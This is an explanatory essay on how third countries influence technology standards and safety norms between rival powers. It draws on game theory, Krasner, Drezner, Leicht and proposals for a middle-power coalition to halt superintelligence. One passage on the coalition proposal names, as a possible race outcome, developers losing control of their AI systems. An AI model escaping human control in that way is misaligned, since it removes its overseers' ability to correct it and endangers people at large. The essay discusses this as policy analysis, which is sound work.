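# How third countries have shaped contested technology standards between rival blocs

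## Standards, safety norms and who counts as a third country

Governments and companies often disagree about the rules for a new technology, sometimes along the line between two rival powers. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over who might hold and test nuclear weapons, and Cold War loyalties also influenced Europe's choice between colour television systems. The United States and China now differ over mobile networks, the running of the internet and artificial intelligence. Most of the world's states lead neither side, but they still sign the treaties, buy the equipment, host the monitoring stations and employ some of the engineers. Political scientists disagree about how far this lets them shape the rules and whether it makes the rivals keep them. The answer depends a good deal on the type of rule.

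### Terms

A *third country* is any state outside the two leading rivals in a dispute, whether neutral, non-aligned or allied to one of them. A *non-aligned state* is a third country with no military alliance with either rival. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement are the best-known examples, but the term also covers Cold War Sweden, which never joined the Movement. An *allied third country* depends on one rival for its defence, as West Germany and Japan depended on the United States in the 1960s. A *bloc* is a leading power together with the states that usually follow it on the matter in dispute, so a state can belong to its protector's bloc on missiles but not on telephones.

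A *technical standard* is a shared specification that lets equipment from different makers work together, such as the one for radio signals between phones and masts. A *safety norm* is a shared rule that limits what states or companies do with a dangerous technology, such as a ban on test explosions. A *lever* is anything a rival wants that a third country can give or withhold, such as a signature, vote, purchase, expertise or component. *Latent capability*, the ability to build a feared technology without having built it yet, can also be a lever. A third country is *hedging* when it keeps ties with both rivals to avoid depending on either.

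Many recent writers use "middle power" instead of "third country", but they disagree about which states it covers. Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment traces the idea to the sixteenth-century Italian writer Giovanni Botero and notes that Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after 1945. In *The Middle Power Moment*, Patrick (2026) finds no agreed definition, criteria or list, and suggests that the category could include most of the G20 apart from the United States and China, including Germany and Japan. *Middle Powers*, by O'Sullivan, Mitter and Yusuf of Harvard's Belfer Center, reserves the term for countries that have placed themselves between Washington and Beijing without committing entirely to either. Its thirteen cases include Turkey, a NATO member, but not Germany or Japan. In the German Marshall Fund collection *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, Sharinee Jagtiani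 defines a technological middle power as any country that holds, or could hold, a critical niche in a supply chain, which includes the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

The term "third country" avoids the quarrel because it describes a position in a dispute and implies nothing about size, wealth or good intentions. It also leaves open whether such countries influence the contest between rival blocs, which some of these writers treat as settled. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe the Cold War's non-aligned states as marginal players who rarely affected the contest between the superpowers. The nuclear negotiations of the 1960s are a good test of that historical claim.

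### Two kinds of dispute

The difference between technical standards and safety norms corresponds to an old distinction in the theory of international cooperation. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, separated situations in which states must avoid an outcome they all dislike from those in which each is tempted to cheat on an arrangement they all want. The two tables below illustrate the contrast. In each cell, the first figure is Rival A's payoff and the second is Rival B's. Only the ranking and relative size of the figures matter.

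In a compatibility dispute each rival has its own standard and would like the other to adopt it.

| | Rival B uses A's standard | Rival B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival A uses A's standard** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Rival A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both rivals do badly if the world splits. Once they have settled on a common standard, a rival that leaves it drops from a payoff of 2 or 1 to 0. Stein calls such an arrangement self-enforcing, by which he means that leaving itself brings an immediate loss, without anyone having to retaliate. The rivals fight over which of the two stable outcomes they end up in.

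A third country can settle the contest. Suppose a large one commits early to B's standard, and access to its market is worth 2 points to any rival using that standard. Rival B will now hold out, because it gets 2 by holding out alone and only 1 by giving in. Rival A then gets 0 if it stays isolated and 3 (its original 1 plus the new market) if it joins, so it joins. With these numbers, the market has to be worth more than 1, the amount the losing side gains from compatibility with its rival. If the market is worth less, both outcomes remain stable, and the country's choice matters only as a hint about which standard others will choose. However many third countries there are, they don't change the contest if equally valuable groups back each standard, because every rival then gets the same bonus whichever standard it uses.

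In a restraint problem the rivals have agreed on a rule, and each would do better by breaking it while the other keeps it.

| | Rival B keeps the rule | Rival B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival A keeps the rule** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rival A breaks the rule** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoners' Dilemma. Whatever the other side does, breaking the rule brings one point more than keeping it (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). So both sides break it and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 2. A third country's choice of side has no obvious effect here, because there is no common outcome it could push the rivals towards.

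A third country's most direct alternative is to withhold something from any rival that breaks the rule. If that loss is worth more than 1 point, each rival does better by keeping the rule. But few third countries have anything a superpower values that much when it believes a weapon is vital.

A third country can also use its own restraint as leverage. Suppose it could build the weapon too, and that doing so would lower each rival's payoff by 1 point in every cell of the table. Each rival would then concede up to 1 point to get its signature. Some states with latent nuclear capability were in roughly this position when the superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. But because the loss is the same in every cell, it does not change the difference in payoff between keeping an agreement and breaking it. The third country can therefore get promises from the rivals in exchange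 for its signature, but they have no new reason to honour those promises afterwards unless it can credibly withdraw.

The last route is detection. Rivals who deal with each other year after year can punish cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites: each side leaves the other's alone because it expects retaliation in kind. How well this works depends on how long cheating goes unnoticed. Let *d* be the value a rival puts on a point next year as a fraction of a point today, and suppose cheating stays hidden for *n* years, after which both sides break the rule for good. The cheater gets 3 points a year for *n* years and 1 a year after that, compared with 2 a year if both stay honest. Honesty is at least as good when *dⁿ* ≥ ½. If discovery takes one year, *d* must be at least 0.5. If it takes four years, *d* must be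 at least about 0.84, and many governments are less patient than that. A third country with sensitive instruments and a reputation for honest reporting can shorten *n* without any power over either rival.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized scholars for treating the Prisoners' Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Fearon goes further and argues against classifying disputes as either coordination problems or Prisoners' Dilemmas, since almost every agreement starts with bargaining over which of many possible texts to adopt and then has to be enforced. Even an arms treaty starts with a phase much like a negotiation over compatibility standards, and third countries may be most useful in that phase. Fearon also found that the longer states expect to live with an agreement, the easier it is to enforce but the harder they bargain over its terms.

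The objection is a good one, and a single table cannot describe a whole case. But the contrast between technical standards and safety norms still holds. Most of the struggle over a technical standard ends once the rivals converge, though it can be hard-fought. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* found that national power decided the outcomes of communications disputes. With a safety norm, the harder part begins after the parties sign. Some disputes involve both a technical standard and a question of safety. Huawei and Ericsson build 5G equipment to the same technical specifications, but governments disagree over whether they can trust the maker.

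### Where the rules get made

Some treaty bodies decide by vote. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, gives every member state one vote at its world conferences, so Fiji's vote counts as much as China's. Third countries can therefore adopt a text over the objections of both rivals if they form a majority. But a revision of the ITU's regulations binds only the states that consent to it. A state that signs and then says nothing for thirty-six months counts as having consented. Member states also keep their "entire freedom" over military radio.

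Other negotiations run by consensus, so any participant can block a text. The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva, which negotiated the NPT and had eight non-aligned members, worked this way, and so do the UN talks on autonomous weapons. At the November 2026 conference on those weapons, a large majority supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push. But all 128 parties had to agree, and the conference settled for a mandate that may produce no legal obligations, according to the Guardian's account as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to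 American as well as Russian opposition. Small states have the same veto, but they are less able to withstand the anger of other states if they use it.

Engineers write the specifications for mobile networks in 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards bodies: two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, the United States, South Korea and India. Most members are companies, which join through one of these bodies. Under 3GPP's *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2025), members seek consensus first and can then vote, with 71 per cent of the votes cast needed to approve a proposal. No corporate group may cast more than sixteen votes, and a new piece of work needs the support of four members. A company normally gains its vote by attending two face-to-face meetings and loses it after missing three in a row, so influence goes to countries whose firms can afford to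 send engineers regularly. Governments can also shape the specifications through regulation. If a country's regulations require a particular option, the specifications must include it, and the working groups are not supposed to debate whether it belongs there.

Third countries can also influence standards through purchasing, without taking part in any standards forum. When a government or network operator picks a supplier, as many did in deciding whether to buy Chinese 5G equipment, the written specification does not change, but money, installed equipment and future bargaining strength shift from one bloc towards the other. This shift is the market bonus in the compatibility table. Sellers can have a similar effect by refusing to supply. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so Dutch export licensing decisions can affect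 factories in China.

### Telling influence from its appearance

Third-country diplomats nearly always say that they made a difference, and the rivals often find it convenient to agree. Four questions help to test the claim. The first is whether the text changed, which successive drafts usually show if the archives are open. The second is whether the rivals accepted it. Signature, ratification and the absence of reservations that gut the text are all evidence of acceptance, and the ITU's consent rule shows why acceptance can't be assumed. The third is whether the rivals' conduct changed, which can be judged by comparing their arsenals, tests, networks and budgets before and after. The fourth, and the hardest to settle, is whether the same thing would have happened anyway, which requires some evidence of what the rivals wanted before the third country intervened.

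A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A purchase can change a rival's conduct without any agreed text, and a resolution can pass by a huge majority and change nothing else. Acceptance of a technical standard usually changes conduct too, since a company that adopts a standard builds to it. With safety norms, one can exist for decades without the other.

The answers can differ, as an invented case shows. Two space powers, Ardel and Brune, are negotiating limits on satellites that can approach and seize other satellites. Corin, a non-aligned state, owns a tracking station that both rent, and its government will not renew the leases unless the treaty requires thirty days' notice of any approach. The first joint draft has no notice clause, but the final treaty requires ten days' notice. Both rivals ratify it, though Brune enters a reservation for military satellites.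 Over the next five years both announce their civilian approaches, which neither had done before, while Brune's military satellites continue to make about six unannounced approaches a year.

A historian then finds in Ardel's archives that its negotiators had drafted a notice clause a year before Corin mentioned one. Brune had refused the clause twice and accepted it only in the week the leases came up. Corin did get Brune to accept a rule for civilian satellites that Brune had been refusing, but it did not come up with the rule or restrain any country's military.

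## The view that the leading powers decide

In the invented satellite case, Corin obtained a clause that one rival already wanted, and the other rival's military carried on as before. Some scholars suspect that most real successes of third countries are similar. They accept that smaller states talk, vote and sometimes win a change of wording, but they hold that the content of a rule depends on what the strongest states want, and that a rule those states dislike will fail or never be put into practice.

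### Krasner and the choice among agreements

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that governments generally wanted to coordinate on communications but disagreed about how, because several arrangements would work and each suited different states. Many theorists at the time treated cooperation as a problem of information. They reasoned that states could all gain from a deal but each feared that the others would cheat, so the main task was to design institutions that exposed cheating. Krasner thought this was the wrong diagnosis for communications.

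The article's subtitle, *Life on the Pareto Frontier*, uses an economic term for the set of arrangements in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Both shared standards in the compatibility table lie on the frontier, since switching from one to the other takes a point from one rival and gives it to the other. Good institutional design can get states to the frontier but doesn't determine where on it they end up. Krasner argued that this depends on their bargaining power.

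Krasner described three ways to use such power. A strong state can keep others out of the negotiation. It can control the order of moves and commit first, which leaves the rest to choose between joining and isolation. It can also use threats and promises to change what each choice is worth. With the payoffs in the compatibility table, threatening Rival B with a penalty of more than 2 points for using its own standard is enough to make it adopt A's, because B then does better with A's standard whatever A does. A state that needs an agreement less than the others do can also credibly walk away.

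Krasner's evidence comes from four areas of communications, where much depended on whether a strong state could get what it wanted alone. Without anyone's cooperation, a government with powerful transmitters can broadcast into another country, and one with satellites can photograph another's territory (remote sensing). In both areas, states disagreed over basic principles and power was very unequal. No international regime, meaning an agreed set of principles and rules, emerged, and Krasner wrote that "stronger states have simply done what they pleased."

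Even strong states had a reason to agree on rules for radio frequencies and telephone networks, because two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other and an international call needs a working network at both ends. Governments settled these rules with little conflict until the 1970s for frequencies and the 1980s for telecommunications, because they cared more about having a rule than about which one. New technologies then changed the stakes and the relative strength of the states involved, so disputes grew sharper and the rules shifted with the balance of power.

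Krasner acknowledged that industrial countries could not completely ignore developing countries' demands for frequencies and satellite orbits, because every ITU member had a vote. In a later book on the satellite dispute, Kai-Uwe Schrogl found that weaker states rallied around principles of equality, which the dominant states had accepted expecting them to have no practical effect. But he also concluded that reform would not have come if the weaker states' material position had not improved.

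This evidence is stronger on compatibility than on restraint. Krasner found that monitoring and information mattered less than power, which is unsurprising where agreements are self-enforcing, but that finding can't be carried over to a weapons treaty. Broadcasting and remote sensing are closer to a restraint problem, because weaker states were objecting to what a strong state did on its own. The weaker states got no regime in either area.

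### Drezner and the largest markets

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, made a similar argument about economic regulation in general. He set it out in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) and summarized it the same year in an essay, *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*. He argued against writers who believed globalization had weakened governments, either because capital would flee strict rules or because campaigning organizations had become too influential to resist.

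Drezner argues that governments regulating large markets can set terms that others follow, because foreign firms want access to those markets. In 2007 Drezner counted two such governments, the United States and the European Union. Whether they agree depends on adjustment costs, the costs to firms, workers and consumers of changing rules they have already adapted to. Globalization raises the rewards of a common rule but hardly reduces these costs. The costs are highest in sectors that people cannot easily leave, such as farming, because people there put more effort into defending their trade politically.

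Drezner called a concert of great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance. This means that no rule works without the agreement of the largest markets, and that their agreement is enough even when everyone else objects. The second is the bolder claim about third countries. In the Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007), Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, set out the four outcomes that follow from this view.

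| United States and EU | Other states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Do not strongly object | Harmonized standards that work |
| Agree | Refuse to go along | "Club" standards, made in a smaller body |
| Disagree | Line up behind one or the other | Rival standards |
| Disagree | Have widely differing interests | "Sham" standards that nobody can enforce |

Other states affect the result in every row, but Drezner held that they influence the process and not the outcome. When they block action in a body with universal membership, the great powers move the matter to another one, a practice known as forum-shopping. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the EU wanted stricter financial rules, which would have been costly for banks in developing countries. The established financial institutions had strong habits of consensus, so the two powers worked through smaller clubs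 such as the Financial Stability Forum. By Drezner's account, they created ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet names and addresses, when the ITU looked like an obstacle on internet matters.

Genetically modified food is Drezner's example of disagreement. American and European farmers, companies and consumers had adapted to different rules, neither government got the other to change its rules, and the remaining countries split between the two systems. Third countries sustain a split like this but do not decide its outcome. This is close to the case in the compatibility table where each side has a valuable group of followers.

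Drezner's theory is easier to test than a general claim that power matters, because market size can be measured before a dispute begins. Without such a measure, anyone could call the winning state "powerful" and the theory could never be proved wrong. But the list of leading powers changes with the subject. Drezner's two were allies, and the members of one, the EU, are third countries in a contest between Washington and Beijing. In a 2007 debate published by the libertarian Cato Institute as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the political scientist Ann Florini objected that China and India would soon have to be among those who decide. Drezner answered that more great powers would make agreement harder. If so, subjects on which the United States and China disagree should now produce mostly rival or sham standards.

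### Leicht on artificial intelligence

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, takes a similar view of attempts to influence the most advanced AI systems from outside the United States and China, which build them. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026) argues against AI safety advocates, many of whom hope other governments can push American and Chinese developers towards caution through regulation, lobbying or treaties.

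Leicht begins with regulation. A European law on which AI products may be sold in Europe nominally leaves an American company free to build what it likes at home. But if the company can't give up its European customers and can't afford to develop a separate product for them, it has to change how it develops AI everywhere. Policy writers call this the Brussels effect, and Leicht agrees that it exists.

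In Leicht's view, though, it works only while few people notice. Mid-level officials negotiate the provisions, companies build up compliance departments, and the law is entrenched by the time politicians object. Leicht suggests this explains the success of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Each later attempt meets opposition sooner, before the law is entrenched. AI is now a subject for heads of government, and the US administration watches closely for foreign rules that bind American technology companies.

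Leicht is no more hopeful about treaties, arguing that the UN has no real power over a matter when a major power is unwilling to cooperate. Campaigners have called at the UN for "red lines" on AI, and some of them think an agreed text would be useful once public concern grows, even if Washington ignores it now. Leicht replies that no American government would let others dictate its AI policy, because the issue is polarised, resisting foreign demands is popular at home, and Washington sees control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity.

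A company that finds a European requirement too burdensome can also turn to the US administration, and European governments know that Washington might retaliate if they insist. Leicht therefore expects the EU to back down on its AI Act wherever the law starts to burden companies. Officials have already delayed its enforcement several times. The delays fit this prediction but don't prove it, since Leicht also blames the slowness of the European Commission and a text that reflects the assumptions of 2023. Leicht considers the safety chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice effective, but doubts that it adds much to SB-53, California's AI safety law.

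Leicht adds that open pressure can backfire. American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against the accusation that they want to import European regulation, and organizations that announce a plan to constrain the United States through foreign law make even modest treaties harder to negotiate. Leicht also thinks it would be impossible to persuade middle powers to join a proposed coalition that would jointly threaten Washington.

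The essay offers less evidence than Krasner's or Drezner's work. It has no set of comparable cases, and its account of fading influence rests largely on two European laws. Its best-supported point is that the GDPR did influence foreign companies. This counts against the view that outside regulation never works, but not against Drezner's view, because he counted the EU among the great powers. Leicht also grants that countries with important positions in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage over AI development, but argues that using it would be economic suicide, so governments would try it only if they felt they had nothing to lose.

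### Looking after interests at home

Leicht therefore concludes that middle powers should concentrate on the effects of AI on their own societies. Criminals and terrorists may target rich countries whose governments have paid little attention to AI, so those governments should invest in defences against misuse. Leicht sees an advantage in their inability to regulate the models, because it leaves them little choice but to fund defences, which may also benefit other countries.

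Leicht worries that AI might move income from a country's workers to American companies. The United States could tax and redistribute that income, but the workers' own government could not. Leicht also fears that a badly handled transition in middle powers could set off conflicts or desperate attempts to halt AI development. Leicht argues that safety advocates would do more good by helping governments with national AI strategies than by asking them to use their bargaining power for a global cause. A middle power that grew stronger this way might one day influence how others develop AI.

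Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses "sovereign AI" to mean a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. The paper treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and describes four ways to manage it.

- A country can specialize in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines and Taiwan with chip manufacture. This takes heavy investment, and a successful company may fall into foreign hands. Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 is the paper's warning.
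- It can align with one superpower in return for access, security and lower costs. It then has little room for manoeuvre if its patron's priorities change.
- It can share the costs and the bargaining with others, as EU members do. Even so, those members still rely overwhelmingly on American firms for cloud services and advanced models.
- It can hedge by combining suppliers from several countries with some capabilities of its own, as Japan does. Hedging demands technical skill and may make every supplier's government suspicious.

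Chatham House is more hopeful than Leicht about third countries' leverage, but mostly as a way to bargain over the terms on which they get models, chips and data centres. The bargaining it recommends could succeed completely without changing any safety rule in the United States or China.

### The price of consent

The paper's example of successful alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. The Emirates used their capital, energy and location to win substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading powers simply decide. They often make concessions to gain other states' consent, which should be unnecessary if their own agreement is sufficient.

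Medicine patents, which Drezner admitted might not fit the model, raise the same difficulty. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization adopted the Doha Declaration, which allowed governments more flexibility over patents when public health was at stake. Drezner pointed out that the United States later narrowed this flexibility through bilateral trade agreements with stricter terms, but the partner countries had to sign those agreements too. In the Cato Unbound debate, Florini added that companies had dropped a lawsuit against South Africa, and that Merck had sold AIDS drugs to Brazil for millions of dollars less than Brazil would have spent to make them itself. Florini credited public campaigning, though Brazil's ability to make the drugs probably helped.

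Mueller thought that the model worked in 75 to 80 per cent of cases but broke down on internet governance. The United States couldn't freely overrule or abandon ICANN, because the companies and groups that took part would leave and the body would lose its credibility. Mueller was defending the influence of private groups, but his point about forum-shopping also applies to third countries. Moving to another forum has drawbacks, and a great power may prefer to make concessions to reach agreement in the one it has.

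Defenders of the view can reply that a concession may itself be a use of power, since Krasner counted promises among the tools of the strong. A concession may also be minor, or the powerful state may withdraw it later, as Drezner thought had happened with medicines. Rivalry between the powers may explain other concessions. Leicht's 2025 essay *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* acknowledges that middle powers can affect the superpowers' calculations, because a strategy may suffer if it drives partners into the rival's camp. Drezner's two powers were allies, so they had less reason to fear this.

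The claim that agreement between the leading powers is enough is weakest where a rule is meant to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. A country able to build nuclear weapons can defeat a ban by building them, however small its market, so even two superpowers that agree completely may have to offer it something in return for restraint.

If the view is right all the same, the historical record should show the following:

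- Final texts follow what the leading powers wanted before third countries intervened, and the changes that third countries win are ones the powers could easily afford.
- Payments for consent are small, or the leading powers stop honouring them once they have the signatures.
- When a majority of states outvotes a leading power, that power stays out of the agreement or moves the matter elsewhere, and its conduct does not change.
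- In compatibility disputes, large buyers affect the result and small ones follow.
- The rivals limit their weapons when their own interests or their relations with each other change, and not when third countries press them to.
- Third countries that press a leading power on something it considers vital meet retaliation and back down.

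## The view that third countries can make rivals bargain

Even a superpower wants signatures, votes, customers and components from other states. When it cannot seize them or find them elsewhere, it has to offer something in return. Some writers conclude that third countries already have more influence than Krasner or Drezner allowed, and that they could have much more if they acted together.

These writers have two kinds of influence in mind. A third country *withholds* when it keeps back something a rival wants until the rival gives way. It *supplies* when it provides something the rivals need for an agreement but cannot give each other, such as a test result both will believe or a compromise text that neither has to accept from the other.

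A rival that can't get a component will spend money to end its dependence on the seller, but it has no such motive to escape from a neutral laboratory that helps it reach a deal it wants. Supplying therefore provokes less retaliation than withholding, but it achieves little when one rival does not want a deal. In the restraint table, withholding has to take more than 1 point from a rule-breaker, while supplying can shorten *n*, the number of years that cheating stays hidden. One asset can serve both purposes. In the invented satellite case, Corin supplied tracking to both space powers and got its notice clause by threatening to stop.

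### Withholding what the rivals need

The most complete current case for withholding concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all economically important work. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, researchers from the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI describe how a group of middle powers could stop anyone from building it, even if the United States and China did not help at first.

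In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), the same researchers explained why middle powers should want to do this. They expect AI to take over most AI research. The leader's systems would then improve faster than anyone else's, until the leader had a decisive military advantage over every other state. Superpowers that foresee this will race. The race could end with one power permanently dominant, with a losing power attacking the leader's AI programme while it still can, or with the developers losing control of their systems, which might mean human extinction.

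Middle powers cannot keep up in such a race, and none can stop it alone. They could ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". For this to succeed, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forced it to. If each of these had an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen only about 41 per cent of the time.

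The argument depends heavily on the leader's advantage growing without limit. If others can copy the leader within months, or if progress levels off before AI takes over its own development, a superpower's allies face a more ordinary dependence. The researchers admit they can forecast less in that case, but they still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence as American and Chinese companies automate their economies.

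Members of the proposed coalition would limit their own AI research and let others verify their compliance. The researchers suggest taking the verification rules from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Under that draft, each member gathers its advanced chips into monitored clusters, and inspectors can investigate suspicious activity at a day's notice. But MIRI expects the United States and China to join early and carry much of the cost. The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal starts without them, so it needs a way to bring them in.

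Trade is the main source of pressure. Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of their AI services, so a superpower that stayed out would lose both components and customers. The loss would grow as more countries joined. The researchers hope that each superpower will eventually see that it could isolate its rival by joining first.

The plan is meant to make a restraint problem work like a compatibility dispute. A ban on dangerous research does not attract a state that wants to do the research, but a trading area does, and a larger one attracts more. That attraction has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, however. If superintelligence would bring permanent dominance, as the researchers believe, a superpower might give up a great deal of trade to get it. The researchers accept this and say the plan depends on acting early,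 because even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that thinks it is close to superintelligence.

The agreement would take effect when its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. This threshold lets governments show they are willing to join without provoking a superpower while the group is still weak. Third countries could reach it alone, since the European Union and India together would just pass it. Beyond trade, members would respond together to more dangerous research by outsiders, moving from sanctions to embargoes and then to full isolation. In the extreme case, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. That last threat is hard to believe against a nuclear superpower. In their earlier paper, the researchers called nuclear deterrence of AI development "exceedingly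 shaky", because the red lines would be vague and nobody could enforce them gradually.

Supporters of this view cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT as precedents for the trade restrictions. The Convention bars its members from selling the most dangerous listed chemicals to states outside it. Members of the NPT may export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under international inspection. Both treaties show that trade rules can put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. But Washington and Moscow supported both treaties, and the restrictions fell mainly on weaker states, so neither is a precedent for third countries using trade to restrain the leading powers.

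Components are probably the coalition's strongest source of leverage. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, but according to MIRI the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from the Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. So Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes in both superpowers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* acknowledges this, but predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". If so, an embargo would cause only one delay, and the coalition would have to get the superpowers to accept its rule before that delay ended.

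Even some writers who want middle powers to cooperate on AI advise against using chip inputs as leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes these inputs as a mutual dependence that should encourage restraint on all sides, and warns that using them to apply pressure would invite confrontation. The research group Forethought instead advises US allies to help the United States beat China, and to use America's need for them to avoid being left behind. This would require less of each country, but the race between the two powers would continue.

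### The temptation to leave

A critic of the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal pointed out that Washington could threaten or reward each member separately until leaving early looked attractive, instead of fighting the coalition as a whole. Alex Amadori, one of the researchers, replied that the first version had not dealt with this problem. Amadori suggested very heavy penalties for members that left, but thought the coalition would ultimately need governments that were deeply convinced of the danger. A government would be hard to tempt if it expected that, even in the best case, superintelligence would lead to an American superpower dismantling its state.

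Suppose ten members of a group would each impose a loss of 0.15 points on a rival that breaks the rule, and a total loss of more than 1 point is enough to deter it. All ten would impose 1.5 points, and if three left, the other seven would still impose 1.05. A government that leaves early therefore keeps the protection and avoids the burden of membership, however sincerely it fears superintelligence. Once only seven remain, each government knows that leaving would end the restraint, and fear of superintelligence can then hold the group together. Penalties for leaving could keep all ten in from the start, provided that the remaining members were willing to punish a country they wanted back.

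Rewards might work better than penalties. Brookings proposes a different coalition, which would build industrial AI and give members access to shared computing and models only while they contributed. MIRI's treaty similarly offers members supervised computing power. But a superpower can offer rewards too, and it can demand loyalty in return. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. The draft, which Reuters reported in August 2026, tells governments that they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

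Leicht doubts that anyone could recruit enough members, and Gabriel Alfour, who helped write the proposal, thinks it almost inconceivable at present that a single country would take the lead. The coalition would need less force if the superpowers had their own reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rivals would then mainly need help checking on each other.

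### Supplying what the rivals lack

Ha-Chi Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that certain third countries are well placed to give this help. Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, calls them "technological swing states", adapting a term from American elections that other researchers had applied to internet governance by 2014. These countries have considerable technical and political capacity and ties to both the United States and China, but they can't force rules on anyone.

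Tran starts from the difficulty of seeing inside an advanced AI system. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters reaches its answers through calculations that even its developers cannot reduce to a simple cause. In one experiment, an image classifier mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Engineers have methods for explaining a model's output, but these tend to produce plausible stories, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Companies also want to keep their systems obscure to protect their designs from competitors, and governments regard disclosure as a security risk.

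Tran compares how regulators are responding to AI with how governments came to regulate medicines. Drug regulators did not need to fully understand how a drug worked, because they could demand trials, records and monitoring after release. AI regulators likewise ask for tests and audits, which gives authority to whoever runs procedures that others trust. Tran argues that when the United States and China cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a capable third country with credible institutions can certify systems, mediate and translate between the two sets of rules.

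Auditing by a third country, if it worked, would matter most for restraint, because quicker detection makes cheating less attractive. But auditors need access, and governments that treat the details of their strongest systems as secrets have reason to keep out a Singaporean inspector as well as a Chinese or American one. Drug regulators could demand evidence because they could block a company's sales, but no third country has that power over a superpower's military programme. Rivals can test a model that is on public sale themselves, so they have less need of an outsider. A certifier also has to be acceptable to both sides, which is harder for an American ally such as South Korea than for a non-aligned state.

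*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that "bridge powers" could also play a commercial role. By drawing on their strong data protection and the rule of law, they could become trusted brokers of reliable AI for industries that need to control their tools. This would bring them customers but would not by itself make either superpower accept a safety norm.

### South Korea, Singapore and India

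Tran identifies three strategies and illustrates each with one country. One, *delay and hedging*, means putting off a firm commitment to either side. Tran's example is South Korea, which depends on the United States for its defence but sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. Washington's 2022 restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China endangered the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix owned there. Seoul obtained waivers that let the companies keep importing American tools without applying for a licence each time. Tran argues that Washington had reason to be lenient, because too much pressure might push Seoul towards Beijing.

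The waivers changed how the United States treated Korean factories for about three years, though perhaps not because of Seoul's bargaining. The Taiwanese company TSMC also received an exemption, according to the South China Morning Post, so Washington may have wanted to spare its partners' factories in general. Tran acknowledged that the Korean position was fragile, and in August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it would end the waivers.

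Annual licences replaced the waivers. American officials approved the first ones a day before the waivers expired, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam 2026) reports that the licences limit quantities and exclude equipment for expanding or upgrading the Chinese plants. South Korea did not respond by siding with China, and it is a signatory of Pax Silica.

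A large planned investment in the United States has not won a relaxation either. SK Hynix wanted to expand its factory in Dalian, in north-east China, and argued that the revenue would help pay for new memory-chip plants in New York State. American officials held up the equipment for Dalian anyway, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). In December 2026 the company's American subsidiary gave up its option to lease the New York site, where it had planned a $45 billion complex, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ma (2026) in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*.

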